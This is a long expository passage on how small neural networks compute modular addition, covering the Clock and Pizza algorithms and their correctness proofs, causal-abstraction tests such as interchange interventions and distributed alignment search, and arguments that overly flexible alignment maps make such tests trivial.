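Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network on 30% of the pairs for p = 113 (about 3,830). After roughly 1,400 rounds of training, the network had memorised these pairs but still did badly on the rest. By round 14,000 it was right on nearly all the unseen pairs, which it could not have done by looking up training answers. They tested its internal activations and concluded that it was turning addition into rotation.

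### The Clock

Later authors named this method the Clock. It uses a whole number k between 1 and p − 1, called the frequency, which sets how far round a circle each number is from the one before it. The method has four steps.

1. Place a and b on the circle at the angles 2πka/p and 2πkb/p, where 2π is a full turn. The network represents each position by two numbers, the cosine and sine of the angle.
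2. Add the two angles, using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. Give each candidate answer c a score for how well its own angle matches the combined angle. The score is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
4. Do this for several frequencies, and add up the scores for each c.

The total score of a candidate c is therefore

S(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

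where the sum runs over the chosen frequencies. The network outputs the candidate with the highest total.

For 5 + 4 with p = 7 and k = 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, so 5 sits at about 257° and 4 at about 206°. Their sum is about 463°, which is one full turn plus 103°. That is the position of 2, which is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score about 0.62, and the others score less than 0.

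The method works for every pair if p is prime. A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. If c is the right answer, then a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every cosine in the sum is 1 and the total equals the number of frequencies. If c is wrong, p divides neither a + b − c nor k, since k is smaller than p. A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so p does not divide k(a + b − c). The angle is then not a whole number of turns, so every cosine is less than 1 and the total is lower than for the right answer.

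The proof requires p to be prime. With p = 6 and k = 2, a wrong answer that is off by 3 has an angle of 2π × 2 × 3/6, which is one full turn, so it ties with the right answer. Adding the frequency 3, where the wrong answer scores −1, breaks the tie. In general, a set of frequencies works for a composite p if no integer greater than 1 divides both p and every frequency in the set.

### Why one frequency is not enough

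In exact arithmetic, a single frequency always gives the right answer when p is prime. A network's arithmetic is approximate, so the margin between the right answer's score and the next highest also matters. If every network score is within e of the algorithm's, the right answer still has the highest score as long as the algorithm's margin is more than 2e.

For p = 7 and k = 1, the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/7), or about 0.62, so the margin is about 0.38. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3 together, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5, so the margin rises to 3.5. For a wrong answer, the cosines for k = 0 to 6 add up to 0 because their angles are evenly spaced round the circle. The cosine for k = 0 is 1, so the other six add up to −1. Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 contribute half of that, because k and 7 − k give the same cosine.

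For p = 113 and k = 1, the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, which is only about 0.0015 below the right answer. Errors of 0.0008 in the scores could reverse the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI hardware, 0.9985 rounds to 1, so the right answer would tie with both its neighbours. Changing the frequency does not help, because for a prime p it only changes which wrong answers come close. At frequency 14, for example, the near-ties are 8 away from the right answer, since 14 × 8 = 112, one less than 113.

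Nanda and colleagues point out that frequencies can correct one another. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. One that is off by 16 scores well at both but negatively at frequency 52. Their network relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one, which is off by 16, scores about 2.59. The margin is then about 2.41, more than 1,500 times as large as with one frequency.

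### The Pizza

The Clock has to multiply numbers derived from a by numbers derived from b, which is awkward for a network that mostly adds and sets negative numbers to zero. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described an algorithm, the Pizza, that avoids this. It places a and b on the same circle and takes the point halfway between them. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line a midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

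The midpoint lies at half the combined angle, or exactly opposite that angle. The network therefore has to double the angle and ignore the difference between opposite directions. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A network can easily compute |x| by setting whichever of x and −x is negative to zero, then adding the two.

The distance of the midpoint from the centre is |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, and this factor carries through to the scores:

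S(c) = Σₖ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

If the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and all the scores at that frequency are close to zero. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Their sums are 8 and 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, so the Pizza's scores at that frequency are the same for both pairs.

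For an odd prime p, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the factor is never zero. It would be zero only if 2k(a − b) were an odd multiple of p, but 2k(a − b) is even and an odd multiple of an odd number is odd. The factor is therefore positive and the same for every candidate c. The proof for the Clock still works if each cosine has a positive weight that does not depend on c, so it also covers the Pizza's formula.

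The Pizza's margins are smaller, however. With p = 7 and k = 1, inputs that differ by 3 have a factor of about 0.22, which cuts the margin from 0.38 to 0.084. The table gives the Clock's margin, which is the same for every pair, and the Pizza's smallest margin across pairs.

| p | Frequencies | Clock | Pizza, worst pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.084 |
| 7 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 113 | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.00002 |
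| 113 | 1 to 56 | 56.5 | 24 |

These figures use exact cosines. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| can differ from cos 2t by up to 0.17, about a hundred times the Clock's margin for p = 113 with one frequency. The proof therefore does not cover a network that uses this approximation unless someone also shows that its errors stay within what the margin allows.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give a proof closer to an actual network. Their network has one hidden layer, in which each unit computes a wave of a single frequency, and they replace the usual non-linear step with squaring to make the mathematics manageable. The scores then contain the square of the Pizza's factor. They prove that if the network uses every frequency equally and the starting points of the waves balance out, the right answer gets the highest score and 2a and 2b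 get the next highest. For 5 + 4 with p = 7, the next highest scores go to 3 and 1. The margin between the right answer and these two grows with p.

The factor arises because their network treats a and b identically. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) lets each unit's waves for a and b start at independent random points and keeps the usual step of setting negative numbers to zero. On average, the scores then depend only on a + b − c, as in the Clock. For any odd prime p, the probability that such a network gives the right answer tends to 1 as the number of units grows. The proof concerns a network's weights rather than an abstract formula, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular finite network is correct.

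### Two algorithms or one

Zhong and colleagues used the Pizza's factor to find out which method trained networks had learned. They compared two networks, with p = 59, that differed in attention, the component that weights each input. Ordinary attention computes these weights from the inputs and so can multiply, while the other network's attention weights were fixed. The right answer's score should depend on a − b in the Pizza but not in the Clock. Their measure, distance irrelevance, divides the variation in that score among pairs with the same difference by its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference accounts for nearly all the variation. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

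Zhong and colleagues also removed all but a few of the circles on which each network placed its inputs. With one circle left, the fixed-attention network was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the network with ordinary attention reached 100%. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza's formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock's for about 75%. They concluded that small changes in a network's design can change which algorithm it learns from the same data.

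Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025). They examined a published network of each kind from the earlier work and found that the activations feeding the first hidden layer formed nearly identical flat discs, as expected for the Pizza. Units in both networks responded most strongly when a and b were close. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not arise naturally in networks like these. Part of the disagreement may arise because distance irrelevance measures the final scores, which are computed several steps after the discs appear.

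How the inputs enter the network also seems to matter. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found no such dependence on a − b in networks that receive a and b side by side instead of adding or averaging them first. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, gave their networks the inputs side by side and likewise found no sign of the Pizza. (Grokking is the delayed jump from memorising to generalising that Nanda and colleagues' network went through.)

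McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the Clock, the Pizza and the methods of other networks are all versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number on both lists.

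Each frequency narrows down the answer, even though a prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by. For 80 + 59, where the answer is 26, frequency 14 gives high scores to 26 and to the numbers 8 or 16 away from it (18, 34, 10 and 42). Frequency 35 gives low scores to 18 and 34, and frequency 52 gives low scores to 10 and 42. Of these five numbers, only 26 gets high scores at all three frequencies.

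McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. Suppose the frequencies are random and the right answer must beat every wrong one by more than a tenth of its own score, with a probability of at least 90%. By their formula, six frequencies are enough for p = 113, and 13 for p = 1,000,000. They note that networks can solve the task with one frequency but rarely learn to, which they attribute to the poor margins.

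### Multiplication as addition in disguise

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that earlier researchers had arranged the numbers in the wrong order when they studied networks trained on modular multiplication. That order made the networks seem to use every frequency at once, with no small set standing out, and so to need a messier method.

For p = 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 when divided by 7, so each number from 1 to 6 has an exponent, called its discrete logarithm. We can multiply 5 by 4 by adding their exponents, 5 and 4, to get 9. The remainders repeat every six powers, so 9 is equivalent to 3, and 3³ leaves remainder 6. Multiplying directly gives 20, which also leaves remainder 6. Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with each number replaced by its discrete logarithm. Likewise, multiplication modulo 113 is addition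 modulo 112.

Nguyen trained a network to multiply modulo 113 and analysed it with the numbers in both orders. In the usual order, the network's representation of the numbers was spread almost evenly over all frequencies, and none of its 512 internal units had more than 85% of its activity at a single frequency. In order of their exponents, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 units passed that threshold. So a researcher may fail to find a network's algorithm because they analysed its inputs in an unsuitable order.

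The correctness proof needs a small change because 112 is not prime. The four frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. If the network used only 2, 8 and 56, any two answers whose exponents differ by 56 would tie. Each product would then tie with its negative, since 3⁵⁶ leaves the same remainder as −1 when divided by 113. Frequency 47 shares no factor with 112, so including it gives the right answer alone the top score. The proof covers only the numbers from 1 to 112, since 0 is not a power of 3.

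### Whether the choice of algorithm matters for knowledge

The implementation condition requires a provably correct algorithm, but any such algorithm will do. The same proof covers both the Clock's formula and the Pizza's, because the two differ only in positive weights that do not depend on c. If a network's answer came from either formula, the answer was not right by luck, and we don't need to know which formula the network used.

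A sensible standard is to describe each algorithm in enough detail to prove it correct. McCracken and colleagues mention David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the method it uses and the way its parts carry out the method. If "add modulo 113" counted as an algorithm, every network that gives the right answers would run it, and the condition would require only correct outputs. Requiring every weight to match would be too strict, because hardly any two networks would then run the same algorithm. The scoring formula with its frequencies listed is detailed enough for a proof, but "combine some random frequencies" is not, because the theorem behind it guarantees a good margin only with a certain probability.

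The choice can still affect how easily a network goes wrong. An error too small to affect the Clock could change the Pizza's answer when the two inputs are nearly opposite. Even networks that run the same algorithm can differ in how easily they go wrong. Sager and colleagues changed how training adjusted each unit in networks that add modulo 31. The standard method concentrated the calculation in about 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer, while the modified method spread it over about 254. Deleting units at random harmed the spread-out networks less.

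But the spread-out networks averaged 97.6% accuracy on the pairs held back from training, against 99.8% for the others. When Sager and colleagues fitted a formula made of waves to the scores of one of these networks, the formula gave the correct answer for all of those pairs. Proving the formula correct therefore does not show that the network's own answers are correct.

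## Test whether the network runs the algorithm

A formula can match a network's outputs even if the network computes them another way. A complete table of sums modulo 113 gives the same answers as the Clock for all 12,769 pairs, so no set of questions could show which of the two a network uses. The second clause of the implementation condition requires that the system run the algorithm, so researchers have to examine what happens between the inputs and the output.

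Reading a network's activations is not enough to show that it runs an algorithm, because they can contain information the network doesn't use. Researchers often train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict some quantity from the activations. Suppose the toy network that computes h = a + b also has a second activation that equals a + b but has no connection to the scores. A probe would find the sum there perfectly, yet the network would give the same answers without that activation. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a network with this kind of unused information and conclude that probes cannot measure what an internal state does. They instead change the state and compare the result with what an algorithm predicts.

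### Matching causes with steps

To compare the algorithm with the network, we treat both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. For example, an algorithm for adding three numbers might first set s = a + b and then output s + c. In a network, the variables are the activations, and the weights determine the rules. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of using its rule, and the later variables are then computed as usual.

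Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the required match in one equation. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The equation is

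τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

and it must hold for every intervention that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. In the toy network, setting h to 42 changes the output to 42, and setting the algorithm's sum to 42 does the same.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own activation, so the definition of implementation has two steps. The first is to redescribe the activations with a reversible function, such as a rotation, which loses no information. The second is to sort the redescribed variables into groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, and ignore any left over. A network implements an algorithm if some allowed redescription and grouping make the equation hold. The allowed redescriptions must be limited, because *The Non-Linear Representation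 Dilemma* (2025) proves that almost any network would otherwise pass.

### Swapping one intermediate result

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, modulo 7, and we suspect that a group of activations holds a + b. We can test this with an interchange intervention.

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It answers 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 0). It answers 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. Record the suspected activations.
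3. Run the base input again, but replace those activations with the recorded ones before the network finishes.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. The source's a + b is 2 modulo 7 and the base's c is still 3, so the output should be 5.

The predicted output, 5, is not the right answer to either question, so a network could not produce it by repeating a stored answer.

If the activations hold b + c instead, the source contributes 5 and the base's a contributes 1, which gives 6. The answer without a swap is also 6, so this result would not show whether the activations hold b + c or have no effect on the answer. With (4, 1, 5) as the source, each possibility below gives a different answer.

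| What the activations hold | Output with source (4, 5, 0) | Output with source (4, 1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 5 | 1 |
| b + c | 6 | 0 |
| a + c | 6 | 4 |
| The whole sum | 2 | 3 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The 343 possible inputs give 117,649 ways to choose a base and a source, and a computer can try them all. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's. Even a wrong hypothesis scores above zero. If the activations really hold b + c, the output still matches the prediction for a + b in one swap out of seven, for an accuracy of about 0.14.

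### Why two numbers need a finer swap

An algorithm for adding two numbers has no partial sum to swap. With p = 7, let the base input be (5, 4), whose sum is 2, and the source input be (1, 4), whose sum is 5. If we find the activations that hold the sum and replace the base's with the source's, the output should change from 2 to 5. We would expect this result whether the network uses the Clock, the Pizza or a lookup table. In each case these activations already hold the answer, so swapping them shows where the answer is but not how the network reached it.

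The Clock allows a more detailed prediction because it holds the combined angle separately at each frequency. Suppose the network uses frequencies 1, 2 and 3, and we swap only the part for frequency 1. The score for a candidate c becomes

cos(2π(5 − c)/7) + cos(4π(2 − c)/7) + cos(6π(2 − c)/7).

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
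| Frequency 1 swapped | −0.50 | −2.02 | 1.10 | −1.35 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| All three swapped | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 |

The output should change to 5, but only narrowly, with a score of 1.40 against 1.10 for the original answer. A researcher can check all seven scores, which makes an accidental match much less likely than checking only the output would.

The same swap also distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza, in which the weight of each wave depends on a − b. The source's inputs, 1 and 4, differ by 3, so under the Pizza the wave we swap in has a weight of only 0.22. The answer 2 then scores about 0.65 and the answer 5 about 0.56, so the output should stay at 2.

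A table could still pass as a Clock. Suppose a network has one activation for each possible answer, and sets the right one to 1 and the others to 0. This pattern is a constant plus equal amounts of every frequency, so swapping one frequency has the same effect as in a Clock that uses them all. Removing frequencies would distinguish the table from a Clock that uses only five. Without those five, the Clock couldn't tell the possible answers apart. The table has 56 frequencies when p = 113, so removing the same five would only lower the right answer's score from 1 to about 0.91, and no wrong answer would rise above 0.09.

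### Removing frequencies from a trained network

Nanda and colleagues made removals of this kind in 2023, in their network trained modulo 113. They first looked for waves in its weights. The weights that convert the input numbers into activations contained six frequencies of noticeable size, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of these five, were enough to reconstruct the weights from the network's 512 hidden units to the 113 scores, with an error of less than 0.55% of those weights' overall size.

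The activations fitted the Clock too. Along each of the ten patterns, the cosine or sine of the combined angle accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the hidden units' activity. The Clock's formula, with a fitted weight for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the more than 1.4 million scores across all pairs.

Like a probe's results, these figures could describe activity that doesn't affect the answer. So Nanda and colleagues also altered the network and measured its loss, which is 0 when the network gives the right answer a probability of 1 and rises as that probability falls.

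| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 hidden units with formulas that each use one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the hidden units' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten patterns from the hidden units' activity | 5.27 |

Without the ten patterns, the network did worse than it would have by giving all 113 answers equal probability, which would produce a loss of about 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. A table would show the opposite pattern. The network improved when only the five frequencies remained, so the rest of its computation seems to have been mostly noise rather than a second method.

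Removing waves shows that the network depends on these waves and hardly anything else, but not that swapping in a wave from another sum would change the answer as the Clock predicts. For the network's last step, we can work out the result of a swap without an experiment. The scores are very nearly a weighted sum of the hidden units' activity, so replacing one wave in that activity replaces the same wave in the scores. This argument doesn't apply to the earlier steps, which combine a and b, because they are not weighted sums.

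### What later work confirmed and revised

Researchers have since found the same waves in quite different networks. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a diffusion model, a network that produces images by gradually removing noise. It learned to add modulo 23, with pictures of the letters A to W standing for the numbers 0 to 22. In the simplest version, where each number always had the same picture, the network relied on waves with frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. One stage held separate waves for a and b, and the next held products of these waves, combined with the signs that the Clock's identities require. Sager and colleagues varied the training procedure instead and found the same kind of calculation under every procedure that led to generalisation, including one that replaces the usual error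 signal with a feedback controller.

The result does not hold for every operation, which tests on addition alone would not reveal. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) confirmed that the frequencies outside the main few hardly matter for modular addition. But in networks trained on modular subtraction, every removal made performance worse, even removing what was left after subtracting the waves from the scores.

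The account of how the network combines its inputs has changed more. Nanda and colleagues described the hidden units with products of waves in a and b. McCracken and colleagues found that a sum of one wave in a and one in b fits the first hidden layer well, and that products are needed only in later layers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that if the units are such sums and treat a and b alike, the Clock's circle of combined angles cannot appear in that layer. There is therefore stronger evidence that these networks compute the Clock's scores than that they multiply sines and cosines to do so.

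This revision matters more for what a researcher may claim than for the question of luck, since one proof covers both formulas. A researcher can still say that the network's scores are sums of these waves, but needs swaps at each step to show that the network follows the four steps of the Clock.

### Finding the alignment map by training

Nanda and colleagues found the relevant patterns by hand, after noticing waves in the weights. For most tasks nobody knows in advance what to look for. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a tiny network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its two activations are the inputs rotated by 20°:

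h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The value of x₁ is spread over both activations, so swapping h₁ alone does not swap x₁. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), replacing x₁ with the source's value should change the output from "false" to "true". Swapping only h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false". If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate again, the total is 1.88 and the output is "true".

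Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of dimensions for each of the algorithm's variables. For each of many swaps, a program rotates the activations, replaces the chosen dimensions with those from the source, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It compares the outputs with the algorithm's predictions and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to reduce the difference.

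Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on a network that receives four objects and judges whether the first pair and the last pair are both matched or both mismatched. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. The search found a rotation with an accuracy of 1.00 for this algorithm in the first layer. Without a rotation, no alignment they tried for it scored above 0.73. Another algorithm stores the identity of the first object and leaves every comparison to the end. It also solves the task perfectly, so it predicts the network's ordinary answers just as well, but it scored only about 0.5, which is chance level for a yes-or-no answer.

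These scores may be somewhat too high, since they come from the same swaps that trained the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a stricter procedure, in which researchers measure accuracy on new swaps.

A second experiment showed that a perfect score can mislead. The language model BERT had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". One of its internal states held the two words before the model had compared them, yet that state scored an accuracy of 1.00 when tested as a record of whether the first word implies the second. Geiger and colleagues discovered this by splitting the state almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word.

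The same thing could happen with a sum. If a group of activations holds a and b separately, swapping the whole group has the same effect as if it held a + b. To rule this out, we can try swapping a alone. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 0), a successful swap of a gives 4 + 2 + 3, which is 2 modulo 7. If no rotation lets us swap a alone, the network has probably done the addition by that point.

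### Reading an imperfect score

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), perfect accuracy for every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. Lower scores are harder to interpret, as Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) found in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then used distributed alignment search to look in every layer for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair, and the whole sum.

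Up to layer 4, the search could locate each of the three numbers separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, it could locate only their sum. Between those layers, the scores changed gradually and no partial sum fitted perfectly. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sums of the other pairs, probably because the model reads from left to right and cannot use the third number while processing the second.

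The hypothesis that a layer holds the whole sum scored perfectly everywhere, even in the early layers, where the model had not yet added anything. Two-number addition had the same problem. The swap brings in all three of the source's numbers in an early layer and their sum in a late layer, so the model gives the source's answer either way. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis trivial because it doesn't explain how the model gets from the numbers to the total.

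They also ask what to conclude if 70% of swaps succeed. The algorithm might be mostly right, or it might be a thoroughly misleading description. In the modulo 7 example, a score of 0.70 could arise if the activations behaved like a + b in 65% of swaps and agreed by chance in a seventh of the rest, or if they held something else that often resembles a + b.

Their solution is to let different algorithms describe different inputs, and to count the inputs that get a nontrivial description. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, one combination of two hypotheses covered 88% of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while each hypothesis alone covered less than half. This suits the implementation condition better than an average does, because a perfect score on a smaller range of inputs might meet the condition, while an average of 0.70 over all inputs doesn't.

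### No number among the causes

If a network passes the test with a suitable alignment map, the causes inside it are arranged as the algorithm specifies. Suppose it answers 95 when given 36 + 59 modulo 113. A researcher could trace the causes through the computer's circuits from the inputs to the scores and find only physical states that people use to represent 95, not the number itself. The alignment map relates these states to numbers, but it is part of the researcher's description and has no effect on the computer.

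The test shows only how the answer depends on the inputs. If the inputs had been 36 and 60, the same chain of causes would have led to 96. Unlike the sensitivity condition, this does not require imagining a world in which 36 + 59 is something else. But the correctness proof is still needed to connect that dependence with the sum, so the test does not supply the contact with numbers that Benacerraf asked for.

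Two mistakes that always cancel do not make a network fail the test. If the network's value for a + b is always 1 too high and a later step subtracts 1, the network still passes, because the alignment map can match each value to the number 1 below it.

An internal state can, in a sense, be about a sum that never affected it. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can misrepresent the thing. In the three-number network, the activations for a + b vary with a + b, and the swaps show that the output depends on them. The activations can also be wrong after a swap. With the source (4, 5, 0), they stand for 2 when the base's a + b is 3. But this account assumes that the inputs and outputs already have meanings. The swaps cannot explain why a particular input pattern stands for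 36, because people decided that when they prepared the training examples.

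## Rule out matches that any network would pass

The researcher chooses the alignment map, so a match between a network and an algorithm may be due more to the map than to the network. Philosophers raised this problem about computation in general long before researchers began swapping activations in networks.

### Rocks and walls

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. In 1992 John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word-processing program. Shagrir, a philosopher who works on computation, points out that a human and a rock would then have the same functional organisation. This is a problem for the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program.

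The trick also works for sums. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its temperature, for example, keeps changing slightly. Someone can label its state at noon "36 + 59" and its state a second later "95". Physical causes took the rock from the first state to the second, so under these labels it has added 36 and 59.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a single sequence of suitably labelled states is not enough to implement a computation. The system must also be one that would have gone through the right states if it had started differently. The rock fails this requirement because nothing about it would have led to "96" if the question had been 36 + 60. But Chalmers also found that a system can meet the requirement if it is given a dial with a position for every other way the program could have run. He therefore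 required the system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same pattern.

*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen authors who have replied to this kind of argument. They generally accept that a free choice of labels makes computation trivial, and add constraints on which labels count. Causal abstraction is a strict constraint. It requires interventions on the network to have the matching effect in the algorithm, which excludes the rock. But Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that a stronger triviality argument succeeds even under this constraint.

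### A map for every algorithm

That argument is a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Denis Sutter and colleagues. If researchers may redescribe a network's activations with any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless.
2. Different inputs lead to different internal states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
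3. In every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that makes the network clearly prefer it.
4. The network has enough layers and activations to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

A network for sums seems most likely to break the condition about losing information. The toy network that computes h = a + b breaks it, because 36 + 59 and 35 + 60 both give an activation of 95. Real networks rarely give two different inputs exactly the same activations. Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 inputs through one of their trained networks and found no two identical internal states.

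The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a network that plainly doesn't add. Suppose it stores the sum, modulo 7, of each of the 343 triples (a, b, c) of whole numbers from 0 to 6. It has one activation for each triple. Given a triple, it sets that triple's activation to 1 and the others to 0, then outputs the stored sum. Nothing in the network corresponds to a + b, but we can build an alignment map under which it counts as adding a and b first.

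1. Number the triples from 1 to 343. Redescribe the network's states so that for every ordinary input, two of the new coordinates, u and v, both equal the number of the triple. Either coordinate alone then tells us a, b and c, so we can declare that u stands for a + b.
2. Take the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 0), and swap u. Now u has the source's number and v has the base's. No ordinary input produces this combination, so we are free to decide which state of the network it stands for.
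3. The algorithm predicts the output 5. Choose a state that makes the network output 5, such as the state for (0, 0, 5) with one activation changed very slightly.
4. Do the same for all 117,306 combinations of two different triples, using a slightly different state each time so that the map stays reversible.

Every swap now gives the predicted answer, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. The same method works if we say that u stands for b + c. In both cases the addition is in the map, not the network, because we had to work out each prediction ourselves to build the map.

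The general proof does this layer by layer. Because there are more real numbers than items in any list, even an endless one, a single coordinate can identify the whole input, and some unused state always produces the required answer.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but it might be too complicated to find. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest assigns the algorithm's variables to groups of unmodified activations. A linear map first rotates or reflects the activations, as distributed alignment search does. A non-linear map first passes them through a second neural network whose steps are all reversible.

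They tested these maps on the Pythia language models, with sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other name. The models came in four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned the task. With non-linear maps, all four sizes scored 100% for matching the algorithm before any training, when their weights were still random. In the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training.

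The training curve also suggests that the map for the smallest untrained model may itself have been learning to do the task. The map's error stayed level for thousands of training steps and then dropped suddenly, much as a network's error does when it goes from memorising to generalising.

Results were similar when a network judged whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched. With linear maps, scores for the algorithm that compares the objects within each pair fell sharply in the last of the three layers. With non-linear maps, they were nearly perfect in every layer, and an untrained network scored over 80%.

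No kind of map scored much above chance for one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object. When the researchers trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 swaps, it fitted more than 99% of them, but with 1,280,000 swaps it never fitted more than 55%. The map was probably too small for the function that the proof describes.

Untrained models can get perfect scores, even though the theorem requires the network to solve the task, because the accuracy score leaves out runs without a swap, which the theorem covers. Without a swap, the map redescribes the network's state and then undoes the redescription, so the network gives its own answer, right or wrong. No map can change that answer, so an untrained network cannot match the algorithm in the theorem's full sense. After a swap, however, the map can produce a state that gives the predicted answer, so a network can score 100% on swaps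 without being able to answer the original questions.

### What is left of the implementation condition

If any reversible map is acceptable, requiring a network to run a provably correct algorithm adds almost nothing to requiring correct answers. A large enough network that gets every sum modulo 113 right would count as running the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm and a lookup table all at once.

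The loss is acceptable for a range this small because a researcher can check all 12,769 sums. A network that gets them all right could not easily have been wrong about any of them, whatever its method. But we would no longer have an explanation of why it is right, and we could not draw conclusions about unchecked sums.

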